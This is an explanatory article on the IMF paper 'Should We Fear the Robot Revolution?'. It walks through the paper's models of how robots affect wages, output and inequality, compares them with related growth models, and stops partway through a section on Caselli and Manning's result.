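# "Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?": the IMF Paper by Berg, Buffie and Zanna

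## What did the paper ask, and how is its model built?

*Should We Fear the Robot Revolution? (The Correct Answer is Yes)* (2018) is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Andrew Berg and Luis-Felipe Zanna of the IMF and Edward Buffie of Indiana University. They study how robots and artificial intelligence would affect output, wages and inequality. Using four related models of an economy, they conclude that automation raises output a great deal and makes incomes more unequal. In their benchmark model, the real wage (what a worker's pay can buy) falls at first and later rises above its starting level, though this can take generations.

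Berg, Buffie and Zanna first published the idea in September 2016 in the IMF's magazine, *Finance & Development*, in a short article without equations called *Robots, Growth, and Inequality*. Wages took 20 years to recover in its baseline case, and the article ended with the option of a basic income funded by taxing capital. They then wrote a full paper, *Should we fear the robot revolution?*, for the Carnegie-Rochester Conference's meeting *The Consequences of Transformative Technical Progress for the Macroeconomy*, and presented it in Pittsburgh in November 2017. The IMF issued it as Working Paper 18/116 in May 2018, and the *Journal of Monetary Economics* published it the same year (volume 97, pages 117–148). The paper gives its authors' views, which are not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management.

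Berg, Buffie and Zanna suppose that robots become more productive and ask what happens to an economy's output and to how people share it, both during the transition and in the long run. They do not forecast when robots will improve, and they remark that nobody knows what the world will look like in 2035. In the paper, "robots" include computers, AI, data, networks and sensors as well as machines with arms, so the term covers a program that does a paralegal's work as well as a driverless truck.

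### Optimists and pessimists

The paper entered a years-old dispute among economists. On the optimistic side, the MIT economist David Autor argued in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that automation usually raises the value of the tasks machines cannot do. The best-known example is the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, and the average branch went from three tellers in 1988 to fewer than two in 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, banks opened over 40% more of them in cities, and the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

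Autor did not claim that this always holds. A builder who is skilled with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator should expect lower pay as excavators become more common. Even workers whose tasks become more valuable may gain little if many others can move into the same work.

Richard Freeman, a labor economist at Harvard, put the pessimistic case in IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world*. If a machine can do your job and earn what you earn, and you own it, you keep the income and have your time free. If somebody else owns it, they collect your old earnings while you look for other work at lower pay. Freeman expected people to keep finding work, because there will always be something at which machines have the smallest advantage. He worried about who would receive the income, and warned of "a new form of economic feudalism" unless workers come to own a share of the capital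 that replaces them.

Both economists accept that workers who compete directly with machines lose and that workers who use them can gain, but they disagree about which effect is larger for pay as a whole. Examples cannot settle that because the answer depends on how much of each kind of capital people build and how quickly, so a formal model is useful.

### What earlier models assumed

Most models available at the time could not produce a fall in wages. Economists usually describe production with two inputs, capital and labor, and treat technical progress as making one of them more productive. In the most familiar version, the Cobb-Douglas function, labor always receives a fixed fraction of output, say 65%, so anything that raises output raises pay by the same percentage. More flexible versions allow labor's fraction to shrink, so inequality can worsen, but the wage still rises because each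 worker has more effective capital to work with. Berg and colleagues regard this as a serious limitation because the choice of function determines the answer in advance, and that answer fits poorly with the long stretches since 1980 in which the wages of low-skill workers fell.

In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012), Sachs and Kotlikoff avoided the problem by splitting production into two stages. Machines and unskilled workers make an intermediate product, and skilled workers turn it into final output. If machines can replace unskilled workers easily enough, better machines lower the unskilled wage. They also added a life cycle in which everyone is unskilled when young, saves part of their wage, invests the savings in machines and skills, and lives off both in old age.

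In the paper's numerical example, machines suddenly become ten times as productive. The unskilled wage immediately drops from 5.10 to 2.53. The young are now poorer and save less, so the next generation starts with fewer machines and fewer skills, and the wage settles at 2.03. Output rises from 18.11 to 51.88, then falls to 22.66, a quarter above where it began. Only people who are already old when the machines improve end up better off.

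*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) presents a later model in which better robots can lower total output after one generation. Robots in this model produce goods on their own, alongside ordinary firms that use machines and labor. When robots improve, savers move money from machines into robots until both earn the same return. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wage falls. If machines take a third of the income in ordinary firms, doubling robot productivity cuts the wage by 29%. Only young workers save, and they save a fixed fraction of what they earn, so the next generation's capital also shrinks by 29%.

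Sachs and colleagues also built a version with a second good that robots cannot make. Once robots have taken over all the work they can do, this economy either grows without limit or contracts. Berg and colleagues call the contraction a "death spiral of perpetual contraction" and think it is much more likely than growth. "Perpetual" is too strong, because in Sachs and colleagues' account the contraction stops once capital is so scarce that firms go back to hiring people for automatable work. The economy may then swing between the two states indefinitely. Autor, who discussed both models, thought the real threat in them was misgovernance, since a suitable tax on capital would let everyone share the gain.

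Berg, Buffie and Zanna objected to the saving. In the United States, they point out, most regular wage earners live from paycheck to paycheck, so it is hard to believe that a fall in wages would starve the whole economy of investment. They also thought the 2015 model had missed a connection between the two kinds of capital, because its robots do nothing to make other capital more useful. A robot that stocks shelves makes a warehouse more valuable, and somebody will want to build more warehouses. (Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose model has new tasks for people appearing as machines take over old ones, had left out traditional capital altogether.)

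The paper therefore rests on two assumptions. The first is that robots are a separate kind of capital that can easily replace human workers and that works together with traditional capital (buildings, roads and conventional machinery). The second is that workers spend everything they earn, so only capitalists save, along with skilled workers in the models that include them. Because of this second assumption, investment rises when income moves from wages to profits, whereas it falls in the models of Sachs and co-authors.

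The assumption that workers save nothing is also extreme, since some employees own shares through pension funds. It means workers never receive any capital income. Partly for that reason, and partly because capitalists are few and rich, Berg, Buffie and Zanna can treat capital's share of income as a measure of inequality.

### The benchmark model

In the benchmark, Model 1, robots can do any job a person can. (In the other three models they compete only for some tasks, only for low-skill work, or only in one part of the economy.) The slides for a January 2018 talk, *Robots, Growth, and Inequality* (2018), by Berg, Buffie and Zanna, put its structure in one line:

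$$Q = F[K,\; V(L,\, bZ)]$$

In the model, L is human labor, Z is the stock of robots, and b is robot productivity, or how much work one unit of robot capital does. The total amount of robot work is therefore bZ. People and robots together supply labor services, V, which combine with traditional capital, K, to produce output, Q. In a warehouse, V is the lifting, sorting and packing, whether people or robots do it, and K is the building and the shelves.

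Each step uses a function with a constant "elasticity of substitution". In full, the two steps are

$$V = \left[e^{1/\sigma_2} L^{(\sigma_2-1)/\sigma_2} + (1-e)^{1/\sigma_2}(bZ)^{(\sigma_2-1)/\sigma_2}\right]^{\sigma_2/(\sigma_2-1)}$$

$$Q = n\left[a^{1/\sigma_1} K^{(\sigma_1-1)/\sigma_1} + (1-a)^{1/\sigma_1} V^{(\sigma_1-1)/\sigma_1}\right]^{\sigma_1/(\sigma_1-1)}$$

Here a and e set the weight of each input, and n scales output. The interesting parameters are σ2, the elasticity of substitution between robots and labor, and σ1, the elasticity of substitution between traditional capital and labor services.

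An elasticity of substitution measures how strongly firms change their mix of two inputs when relative prices change. Suppose the warehouse uses 100 hours' worth of robot work for every 100 hours of human work, and robot work becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, the firm moves to about 105 hours of robot work per 100 human hours. The figure rises to 130 hours with an elasticity of 2.5, 169 with 5, 287 with 10, and more than 820 with 20. If the elasticity is infinite, which is called perfect substitution, robots replace labor at a fixed rate however many there are, and the firm buys whichever is cheaper.

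The effect of cheaper robots on income shares depends on whether the elasticity is above or below one. If it is below one, the firm spends less on robots relative to labor when their price falls, because it buys only a few more. If it is above one, relative spending on robots rises and labor's share of the combined spending falls. Berg, Buffie and Zanna set σ1 low and σ2 high, so robots substitute easily for workers, but neither can easily replace the building.

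Firms compete, so prices equal costs and each input earns what one more unit of it adds to output. The number of workers is fixed, and the wage moves until firms hire all of them. The model therefore has no unemployment, and any harm automation does to workers shows up in their pay. Berg and colleagues wrote in 2016 that if wages fall, the owners of capital buy the extra output from automation, at first mostly by investing more and later by consuming more as well.

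Capitalists in the model plan over an infinite future and decide each year how much to consume, how much to invest in robots and how much to invest in traditional capital. They discount future well-being at 6% a year, and both kinds of capital wear out at 5% a year, so capital must earn 11% a year before wear to be worth maintaining. Capitalists build more when it earns above that rate and let the stock shrink when it earns less. In the long run, or steady state, both kinds of capital earn 11% and their stocks have stopped adjusting. Neither stock changes on the day robots improve, and reaching the new steady state takes time because building quickly costs extra.

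Technical progress is a rise in b, which the model takes as given and assumes requires no spending on research. A tenth of the improvement arrives immediately, which the authors interpret as better software running on existing hardware. After that, b rises by about 14% of the remaining gap each year, so half the improvement is in place after four years and 90% within fifteen.

### Choosing the numbers

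The model has no simple solution for the years between the first shock and the long run, so Berg and colleagues computed the results for those years numerically. That required a value for every parameter.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| σ1 (traditional capital and labor services) | 0.5 | Estimates run from 0.4 to 1.2; 0.5 is in line with newer ones |
| Labor's share of income | 61% | US figure for 2013 |
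| Traditional capital's share | 35% | US data on income shares |
| Robots' share | 4% | Makes robots about a tenth of all capital, close to the US share of information capital |
| Response of robot investment to its profitability | Half that of traditional investment | The authors' guess |
| σ2 (robots and labor) | 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and infinity | No econometric estimate known to the authors |

Most of these choices are ordinary. The exception is σ2, which strongly affects the results and for which Berg, Buffie and Zanna had only suggestive evidence. Maya Eden and Paul Gaggl fitted a model with a different arrangement of inputs to US data for 1950–2013 and concluded that the elasticity rose from 2.5 to 3.3 after the late 1990s. Berg, Buffie and Zanna fitted their own arrangement to the same data and got 2.13. Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that one industrial robot directly eliminates 10.6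 jobs suggested a higher elasticity, though the 10.6 figure depends on assumed values for how labor and robot supply respond to prices.

The lowest value Berg, Buffie and Zanna list, 2.5, is already a little above what they inferred from the historical record. They defend the higher values by arguing that the record mostly concerns ordinary information technology, which could replace people in far fewer tasks than the coming machines would. AI experts expected substitution to become much easier, and driverless vehicles alone could change the figure for transport. This is a reasonable argument for trying high values, but it rests on a forecast about technology, and the authors were reluctant to settle on any single number.

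## Why do wages fall first, and when do they recover?

The value of σ2 determines whether better robots lower the wage at all. When robots improve, the economy at first has the same buildings and machinery but more labor services to combine with them. This affects the wage in two ways.

Each unit of labor services is worth less because there is less traditional capital to go with it. A warehouse with twice the lifting and packing capacity but the same shelves does not ship twice as many parcels. However, each worker now adds slightly more to labor services, because people and robots are not identical and some human work becomes more useful when there is more robot work around it. The wage equals the amount of labor services a worker adds multiplied by the value of each unit.

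In the benchmark calibration, a 1% rise in total labor services lowers the value of each unit by 0.7% (traditional capital's income share, 0.35, divided by σ1, 0.5). It raises what a worker adds by 1/σ2, which is 0.4% when σ2 is 2.5. The wage therefore falls by 0.3%. In general, as Berg and colleagues show, better robots lower the wage at once if

$$\sigma_2 > \frac{\sigma_1}{\theta_K} = \frac{0.5}{0.35} = 1.43$$

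where θK is traditional capital's share of income. Every value of σ2 in their simulations is above 1.43.

The immediate fall is small. Robots account for only about 6% of the cost of labor services at the start, so a 10% improvement in robots adds 0.6% to labor services and lowers the wage by just under 0.2%. The larger fall comes later, as capitalists buy more robots. A 10% increase in the number of robots has the same effect on the wage as a 10% improvement in their quality.

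Berg and colleagues call the condition for an initial fall in wages weak, but whether it is weak also depends on σ1. Across the published estimates of σ1, the value that σ2 must exceed for the wage to fall at once ranges from 1.1 to 3.4. If σ1 were 1, this threshold would be 2.86, and robots with a σ2 of 2.5 would raise the wage immediately. At the σ2 of 2.13 that Berg and colleagues inferred from US data, the wage falls at once only if σ1 is below about 0.75. The initial fall is therefore well supported only if future machines replace people much more easily than past information technology did.

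### How the recovery works

Better robots also push the return on traditional capital above the 11% that capitalists need, so capitalists build more of it, which raises the wage. At the starting income shares, 1% more traditional capital adds 0.7% to the wage, enough to offset a 38% increase in robot work. The offset weakens as robots supply a larger share of labor services.

The wage eventually rises above its old level. When traditional capital has grown just enough to restore the old wage, robot work is still cheaper than it used to be. With people costing the same and robots costing less, a firm's costs can equal its price only if traditional capital earns more than before. Its return is therefore still above 11%, so capitalists keep building it, which bids up the wage further. They stop when the return is back to 11%, and by then human work has become expensive enough to offset the cheaper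 robot work.

This makes it possible to calculate the long-run wage by hand. In the main case, σ2 is 2.5 and robots become three times as productive. Once both kinds of capital earn 11% again, a unit of labor services must cost what it cost at the start. People made up 93.85% of that cost and robots 6.15%. If x is the new wage divided by the old one, then

$$0.9385\,x^{-1.5} + 0.0615 \times 3^{1.5} = 1$$

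The exponent 1.5 is σ2 minus one. The robot term has grown from 0.06 to 0.32, so the human term has to shrink to 0.68. This requires x = 1.24, which means the wage ends 24% higher.

When the wage rises by a factor of 1.24, the number of workers firms want per unit of output falls by a factor of 1.24 to the power 2.5, or 1.71. Because the number of workers is fixed, output must grow by the same factor for everyone to have a job. Traditional capital also grows by 71%, and the stock of robots becomes almost nine times as large. Workers end up better off, but because output grows more than wages, labor's share of income falls from 61% to 0.61 × 1.24 / 1.71, or 44%.

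For small improvements in robots there is a simpler formula. The percentage rise in the wage is the improvement multiplied by the ratio of robots' income share to labor's, 0.04/0.61, and the rise in output is σ2 times that. Robots that are 10% better thus raise the long-run wage by 0.7% and output by 1.6%. (The appendix to the paper prints the ratio in the output formula upside down. The version in the main text, equation 15, is the correct one.)

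Berg and colleagues also calculated what would happen if capitalists could add robots but no traditional capital.

| σ2 | Improvement in robots | Wage, traditional capital fixed | Wage, full model | Output, traditional capital fixed | Output, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% | −11% | +24% | +21% | +71% |
| 5 | 50% | −9% | +8% | +12% | +47% |
| 10 | 30% | −11% | +12% | +12% | +202% |

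Without new traditional capital, the wage never recovers. Most of the growth in output disappears too, and so does most of the growth in robots, because capitalists buy many of their robots to go with new buildings and machinery. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds a similar result through a different mechanism. In its model, the wage rises by 2.8% if firms can rent as much capital as they want at a constant price, but drops by 9 to 10% if the total stock of capital is fixed. With a fixed stock, automation pushes up the price of capital, so the saving from automating a task shrinks from 20% to 3 or 4%, while displaced workers still have to compete for the tasks that remain. Berg and colleagues hold only traditional capital fixed, but in both models workers gain only if the supply of capital can expand.

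The rows of the table assume different improvements in robots, so they do not isolate the effect of σ2. If robots improve by 50% in both cases, the same calculation gives a 4% higher wage and 10% more output at a σ2 of 2.5, against 8% and 47% at a σ2 of 5. Labor's share ends at 58% with the lower σ2 and 45% with the higher one. A higher σ2, which means that people are easier to replace, also makes the wage fall further at first. In their 2018 slides, Berg and colleagues called this combination of a larger initial loss and a larger eventual gain a "difficult intertemporal tradeoff for labor".

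### Twenty years below the old wage

Wages fall before the long-run gain of 24% arrives. In the simulation of the main case, robots are at first so profitable that capitalists divert money to them from traditional capital. The stock of traditional capital shrinks by 4% in the first five years and does not pass its starting level until year 14. Workers therefore compete with more robots and have fewer buildings and machines to work with. Output grows throughout, and the share of income going to capital rises from 39% to 43% by year ten. The wage does not pass its old level until year 20. After that it rises steadily, though never as fast as income per person.

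Improvement in robots is the model's only source of growth, so the wage would have stayed at its "old level" if robots had not improved. In an economy where pay was already rising, the same result would put the wage below its earlier trend without necessarily cutting pay.

For each group, Berg and colleagues calculate the constant change in consumption that would be as good or as bad as the whole path. Capitalists gain the equivalent of 23.7% of their initial consumption, while workers lose the equivalent of 1.05% of theirs.

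The loss is only 1% despite two decades of lower pay because the wage is only modestly below its old level in those years and later gains offset much of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wage is 3% below its old level for twenty years and 3.5% above it ever after. At the model's discount rate of 6% a year, the first twenty years get 70% of the weight and all later years get 30%. The net loss is 0.7 × 3 minus 0.3 × 3.5, or about 1%. At a discount rate of 10%, the first twenty years get 86% of the weight and the loss doubles to about 2%. The full simulation shows a similar effect. When Berg and colleagues gave workers a discount rate of 8 to 10%, on the grounds that people who do not save may be less patient, the loss rose to between 1.86% and 2.31%.

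These figures also assume that the same worker earns the wage over the whole path. Someone aged 45 when robots start to improve would retire at about the time the wage recovers, and so would bear only the losses. The 1.05% figure underestimates that person's loss at any discount rate.

### When robots replace people perfectly

If σ2 is infinite, meaning robots and workers are perfect substitutes, a worker can earn no more than it costs to rent robots that do the same job. Adding traditional capital no longer makes workers scarce, because capitalists can always add robots along with it.

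Berg and colleagues call the result an economic "singularity". Once human work is a negligible part of all work, doubling both kinds of capital doubles output, so the return on capital stays above 11% and capitalists keep building. Output grows forever, and labor's share of income approaches zero. This growth can be slow. In their simulation of this case, which sets σ1 to 1 and raises robot productivity by two-thirds, their growth formula gives a long-run rate of about 1% a year.

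The wage in that simulation ends up permanently 13.4% lower. Capitalists divide their investment between robots and traditional capital so that both are worth building, and better robots barely change that division. Since each dollar of robots now does more work, there is less traditional capital for each unit of work. If building quickly cost nothing extra, every 1% improvement in robots would lower the long-run wage by 0.35%.

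*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models, derives the same relationship when technology in general also improves. Wages can then rise even if robots are perfect substitutes for workers, but only if general productivity grows fast enough. If the capital share is 35% and robots improve by 10% a year, general productivity must grow by 3.5% a year just to keep wages level.

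Berg and colleagues' long-run equation implies that endless growth does not require perfect substitution, although they are right that wages behave very differently under very high and perfect substitution. In the worked example, the robot term rose from 0.06 to 0.32. If robots became 6.4 times as productive, it would reach 1, leaving no room for the human term. No wage, however high, could then bring the cost of labor services back up to its old level. The return on capital would stay above 11% and the economy would grow without end. The improvement needed is smaller when σ2 is higher: about a doubling at a σ2 of 5, 36% at 10 and 16% at 20. The last row of the table, a 30% improvement at a σ2 of 10, is just short of the threshold, which is why output triples there.

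Labor's share still goes to zero in this kind of endless growth, but the wage eventually rises. As long as people and robots are not perfect substitutes, more robots and more capital make human work slightly more valuable. In the long run, the wage grows at 1/σ2 times the rate of output, or a fifth as fast if σ2 is 5. Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion for a simpler production function, in which wages stagnate only if substitution is perfect. The long-run equation does not show how long the wage would first spend below its old level.

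### The same race in other models

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also find that wages depend on whether capital accumulates quickly enough to keep up with automation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can do every task a human can.) But they model progress differently from Berg and colleagues, whose robots can do all kinds of work from the start and get better at it. In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks need different amounts of computation. Machines can do the simpler tasks as well as people can but can't do the harder ones at all, and over time they become able to do harder tasks.

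Automation initially raises wages, because capital takes over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest. Past a certain point wages fall, because too many people are competing for too few tasks. Eventually some workers have to return to tasks that machines can do, and then a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. With the capital stock that Korinek and Suh start from, this happens when machines can do 82% of tasks. Accumulating more capital postpones this.

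They simulated four scenarios:

- Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows at about 2% a year and total wages rise almost as fast.
- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete.
- Machines can do everything within five years. Wages collapse after about three.
- Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then begin to rise again around year nine, once capital has caught up.

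The fourth scenario is closest to Berg and colleagues' main case, though the wage falls much further. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, it drops to about 64% below its starting level. It starts to rise again in year nine, whereas the wage in the IMF model regains its starting level in year 20, so the two dates are not comparable. The size of the fall is also hard to defend as an estimate. Trammell and Korinek point out that the wage under full automation depends on how productive people are relative to machines in the same task, and that past data are consistent with very different values for this relative productivity.

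The two models agree more closely on what stops a recovery. Korinek and Suh show that if capital could adjust instantly, more automation would always raise wages as long as some tasks remained for people, but wages would drop to the floor as soon as none did. Berg and colleagues find the same break between high and perfect substitution. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, their long-run formula implies that wages also collapse if the tasks left to people shrink by more than 18% a year, even if some always remain.

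In the IMF model, capitalists can produce everything except people. Korinek and Suh also consider what happens if production needs something else in fixed supply, such as minerals, so that capital cannot keep accumulating at the same pace. When they give such a resource a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the scenario with slow automation, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarcer than capital. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5%. In their model, machines could still raise wages in the long run with a share of 5%, provided the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 20. This is a weaker obstacle than in Korinek and Suh, but the range of elasticities that Berg and colleagues considered includes 20.

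Each of these recoveries requires someone to pay for the new capital, and in the IMF model only capitalists do. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, let workers save too, and ask when automation can continue without their savings. They define "breakaway" as the point at which saving out of income from capital and "artificial labour" (machines that do human work) is enough to maintain the existing machines and pay for further automation. An economy can reach this point while people still do many tasks. Automation that lowers output can still bring breakaway closer if it moves enough income from workers to the owners of machines.

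In Edhan and Hellman's model, more artificial labor always adds to the saving that finances automation, but it lowers labor income only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is above 1/α, where α is capital's share of income. This is Berg and colleagues' condition with σ1 equal to 1, and a capital share of 35% again gives a threshold of 2.86. Automation can become self-financing while wages rise if the elasticity is below the threshold, but above it, the investment that makes automation independent of workers' savings also reduces their pay. Edhan and Hellman hold traditional capital fixed, so their result corresponds to the first fall in wages and leaves out the later recovery.

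## Do the usual grounds for optimism change the result?

In the benchmark model, robots compete with people in every job, and the wage takes about twenty years to recover. Optimists would object that robots may be able to do only some tasks, that they may make skilled workers more productive, and that some industries may have little use for them. Berg and colleagues modeled each of these objections. In every version, automation still raises output and widens inequality, but who loses, and for how long, varies a good deal.

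### Some tasks stay human

In Model 2, robots can do only part of the work:

$$Q = F[H(K, L_2),\; V(L_1, bZ)]$$

L1 is the number of people doing work that robots can also do. L2 is the number using traditional capital to do tasks that only people can do. In the warehouse, robots might pick and pack while people deal with customers. Anyone can switch between the two kinds of work without retraining, so both pay the same wage.

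Better robots make human-only work more valuable, as Autor argued. But people who lose out in picking and packing move into that work, and the wage must fall until firms hire them all. How far it falls depends on σ3, the elasticity of substitution between traditional capital and human-only labor. If σ3 is low, a firm with a given amount of building space has little use for extra staff. With workers evenly divided between the two jobs, better robots raise the wage at once only if σ3 is above 1.2 (when σ2 is 2.5) or 2.9 (when σ2 is 5). Berg and colleagues know of no evidence that σ3 exceeds even σ1, which they set at 0.5.

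The table compares the two models when σ2 is 2.5 and robots become three times as productive. The last two rows give each group's gain or loss over the whole path as a change in consumption.

| | Model 1 | Model 2, σ3 = 0.25 | Model 2, σ3 = 0.5 | Model 2, σ3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, long run | +71% | +43% | +45% | +50% |
| Wage, long run | +24% | +19% | +19% | +19% |
| Labor's share, long run | 44% | 59% | 58% | 56% |
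| Workers, whole path | −1.05% | −3.0% | −2.2% | −0.6% |
| Capitalists, whole path | +23.7% | +32.2% | +28.5% | +23.9% |

Labor keeps a much larger share of income in Model 2 than in Model 1, mainly because output grows less, but workers do not earn more as a result. Unless σ3 is higher than σ1, the wage stays below its old level for four to eight years longer than in Model 1 and falls further.

Human-only tasks remove the benchmark's worst outcome, in which perfect substitution permanently lowers the wage. With σ1 and σ3 at 0.5, firms cannot produce without some human-only work, so output cannot grow without limit. Even if robots were perfect substitutes in all other tasks, everyone would eventually work in human-only tasks, and the paper's long-run equation then implies a higher wage.

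The wait can be very long, however. Berg and colleagues calculated the lowest point of the wage and the length of the low-wage phase in Model 2 for many parameter values, including these:

| | σ2 = 2.5 | σ2 = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | −5.3%, 27 years | −20.6%, 38 years |
| σ1 = 0.75 | −2.1%, 20 years | −16.2%, 45 years |
| σ1 = 1 | no fall | −14.8%, 51 years |
| Investment responds much more strongly to profits | −7.9%, 21 years | −36.0%, 24 years |
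| Most favorable mix with a fall in wages | −1.4%, 12 years | −15.6%, 24 years |

Faster investment shortens the low-wage phase but makes it deeper, because robots also arrive sooner. The 12-year case requires a higher σ1, investment that responds more strongly, and capitalists more willing to postpone consumption.

Berg and colleagues conclude that no parameter except σ2 and the size of the improvement in robots has a large effect by itself. Their own results contradict this for σ1. When σ2 is 2.5, raising σ1 from 0.5 to 1 removes the fall in wages, and 1 is within the range of published estimates. When σ2 is 5, wages fall whatever the value of σ1, so the case for a long low-wage phase again depends on robots being very good substitutes for people.

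In the most extreme simulation, σ2 is 20 and robots improve by only 20%. Investment in robots immediately jumps from 1.8% to 6.2% of output and is still rising fifty years later. After 283 years, the wage is still 1% below its old level, though by the long-run equation it ends about 8% above it. No economy would go three centuries without some other change, so the 283-year figure is of little use as a forecast. But in this simulation, anyone alive when the robots improve would see the wage stay below its old level for the rest of their life.

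### Robots that help skilled workers

Many economists in 2018 expected automation to replace low-skill workers and make skilled ones more productive. Model 3 therefore reserves the human-only tasks for skilled workers.

This makes the early fall in the low-skill wage much larger. A 1% rise in labor services lowers the value of each unit by 1.3%, against 0.7% in Model 1, because each unit has less skilled labor as well as less traditional capital to work with. If σ2 is 2.5, the wage falls by 0.9% instead of 0.3%. For the wage to fall immediately, σ2 now has to exceed only 0.77, compared with 1.43 in Model 1.

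Investment also does not reliably restore the low-skill wage, because capitalists can add buildings but not skilled workers, whose pay rises as they become scarce.

The average wage must still rise in the long run. Robots account for 4% of costs, so a 10% improvement makes output about 0.4% cheaper to produce. Competition prevents firms from keeping the saving as profit, and both kinds of capital end up earning 11% again, so owners of capital earn no more per dollar invested. The saving has to go to workers. For small improvements,

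$$\theta_S\,\hat{w}_S + \theta_L\,\hat{w} = \theta_Z\,\hat{b}$$

where the θs are the income shares of skilled workers, low-skill workers and robots, and the hats mark percentage changes in the two wages and in robot productivity.

The equation does not show how workers divide the gain. If σ2 is 5 and both σ1 and σ3 are 0.5, a 10% improvement in robots eventually raises the skilled wage by 4.4% and lowers the low-skill wage by 2.9%. The skilled workers' gain is worth 1.3% of initial output. Of that, 0.4 points come from better robots and 0.9 points from low-skill workers' pay.

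In Berg and colleagues' simulations, the low-skill wage falls by 26–56% in the long run, while the skilled wage rises by 56–157% and output grows by 30–105%. The share of income going to low-skill workers drops from 31% to 8–18%. Robots become four times as productive in these runs, compared with three times in the main case of Models 1 and 2, but this explains only part of the difference in results. With a threefold improvement, the largest fall in the low-skill wage under the same equations is 45% instead of 56%.

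Model 3's result also depends less on a forecast about future robots. Berg and colleagues inferred their σ2 of 2.13 from past US data using Model 3's arrangement of inputs. If σ3 is half of σ1, which they consider typical, the low-skill wage is permanently lower whenever σ2 is more than 1.82 times σ1. With σ2 at 2.13, this happens for any σ1 up to 1.17, which covers nearly all published estimates of σ1. In Model 1, the same σ2 produces even a temporary fall only if σ1 is below about 0.75.

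The weak point is the assumption that the supply of skilled workers is fixed. Berg and colleagues defend it with data on US men with less than ten years of work experience. College graduates' share of the hours these men worked stayed at 40% between 1975 and 2015, although the pay advantage of skilled workers rose by 80%. The data leave out women and older workers. Caselli and Manning (2017), however, point out in *Robot Arithmetic* that employment in different occupations has changed enormously while relative wages have changed only modestly, as one would expect if people choose their occupations according to pay. If people could move freely between occupations, they would all gain in the long run, as in Model 2.

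Changing occupations is easier at the start of a career than in the middle. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade. They expect the economy to create more jobs than automation replaces, but only about one in seven of these workers could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Model 3 therefore probably describes people already in work better than Model 2 does, though Model 2 may better describe their children.

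### Industries without robots

Autor suggested that displaced workers could benefit from growth in industries that are hard to automate. As automation makes people richer, they spend more on home nursing, elementary education, entertainment or psychotherapy, and those industries need staff. Model 4 adds such an industry to Model 3. The new industry employs skilled and low-skill workers but no robots, and low-skill workers can move into it freely.

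Higher incomes do raise demand for the industry's services, but workers who lose their jobs to robots also look for work there. If the industry relies mainly on low-skill labor, these workers let it expand at low cost, so the price of its services rises little or even falls, and there is little upward pressure on the low-skill wage. If it relies mainly on skilled labor, the price rises sharply, but skilled workers receive most of the benefit and everyone pays more for the service.

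Berg and colleagues simulated both possibilities, with 1.6 low-skill workers per skilled worker in the new industry and with 0.44. In both cases, low-skill workers did worse than in Model 3 and skilled workers did better. Model 4 became milder than Model 3 for low-skill workers only in the very long run. Making consumers much more willing to switch between the two kinds of goods had almost no effect. Both groups' wages could rise, but only by a few percent, and only if the improvement in robots was slight and σ2 was not too high.

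Berg and colleagues varied how consumers respond to prices but not to income, which is also part of Autor's argument. In Model 4, someone whose income doubles buys twice as much of everything if prices do not change. If people spend a growing fraction of their income on care and teaching as they become richer, demand for care workers and teachers would grow faster than in the model. Berg and colleagues' rejection of Autor's argument is therefore less complete than they suggest.

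### New work for people

None of the four models includes the invention of new kinds of work. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, machines take over existing tasks while firms develop more complex ones that only people can do. If automation makes labor cheap relative to capital, developing tasks that use labor becomes more profitable. Under the right conditions, automation and the creation of tasks eventually advance at the same pace. According to Berg and colleagues' summary, a burst of automation then raises the wage in the long run, and labor's share of income returns to its original level. When the model has two groups of workers, the pay gap between them widens for a time and then closes.

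Acemoglu and Restrepo's result on new tasks is a more serious challenge to the IMF paper than an industry without robots, because labor's share of income falls permanently in all the paper's models. Berg and colleagues reply that the result requires strong restrictions on technology and an unusual assumption about labor supply. They also note that Acemoglu and Restrepo's model does not show how the level of wages changes during the transition. Both points are fair, but they do not justify leaving new tasks out. Whether new tasks help depends on how quickly they appear and on whether machines can do them as well. Model 1 excludes them by assuming that robots can do any job. In Model 2, they could steadily enlarge the part of the economy that needs people, and the wage might recover sooner.

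### Do workers gain on average?

Caselli and Manning appear to reach the opposite conclusion from the IMF paper. They prove that new technology raises the average real wage if investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data show them becoming cheaper. If there is only one kind of worker, the wage must rise. The proofs assume competitive markets, constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output) and a constant interest rate, but they place almost no restriction on what the technology does.

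Except when output grows forever, Models 1 to 3 satisfy these conditions in the long run, and their results agree with the theorem. The wage rises in Models 1 and 2, and the average wage rises in Model 3, although low-skill workers lose. Caselli and Manning compare economies that have finished adjusting and state that they do not model the transition, so they do not contradict a claim about the first twenty years.

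They also show how wages can fall. For one good and one kind of worker, and in the notation of the IMF paper, their result is

$$L\,\Delta w = \Delta Q - (K+Z)\,\Delta r$$

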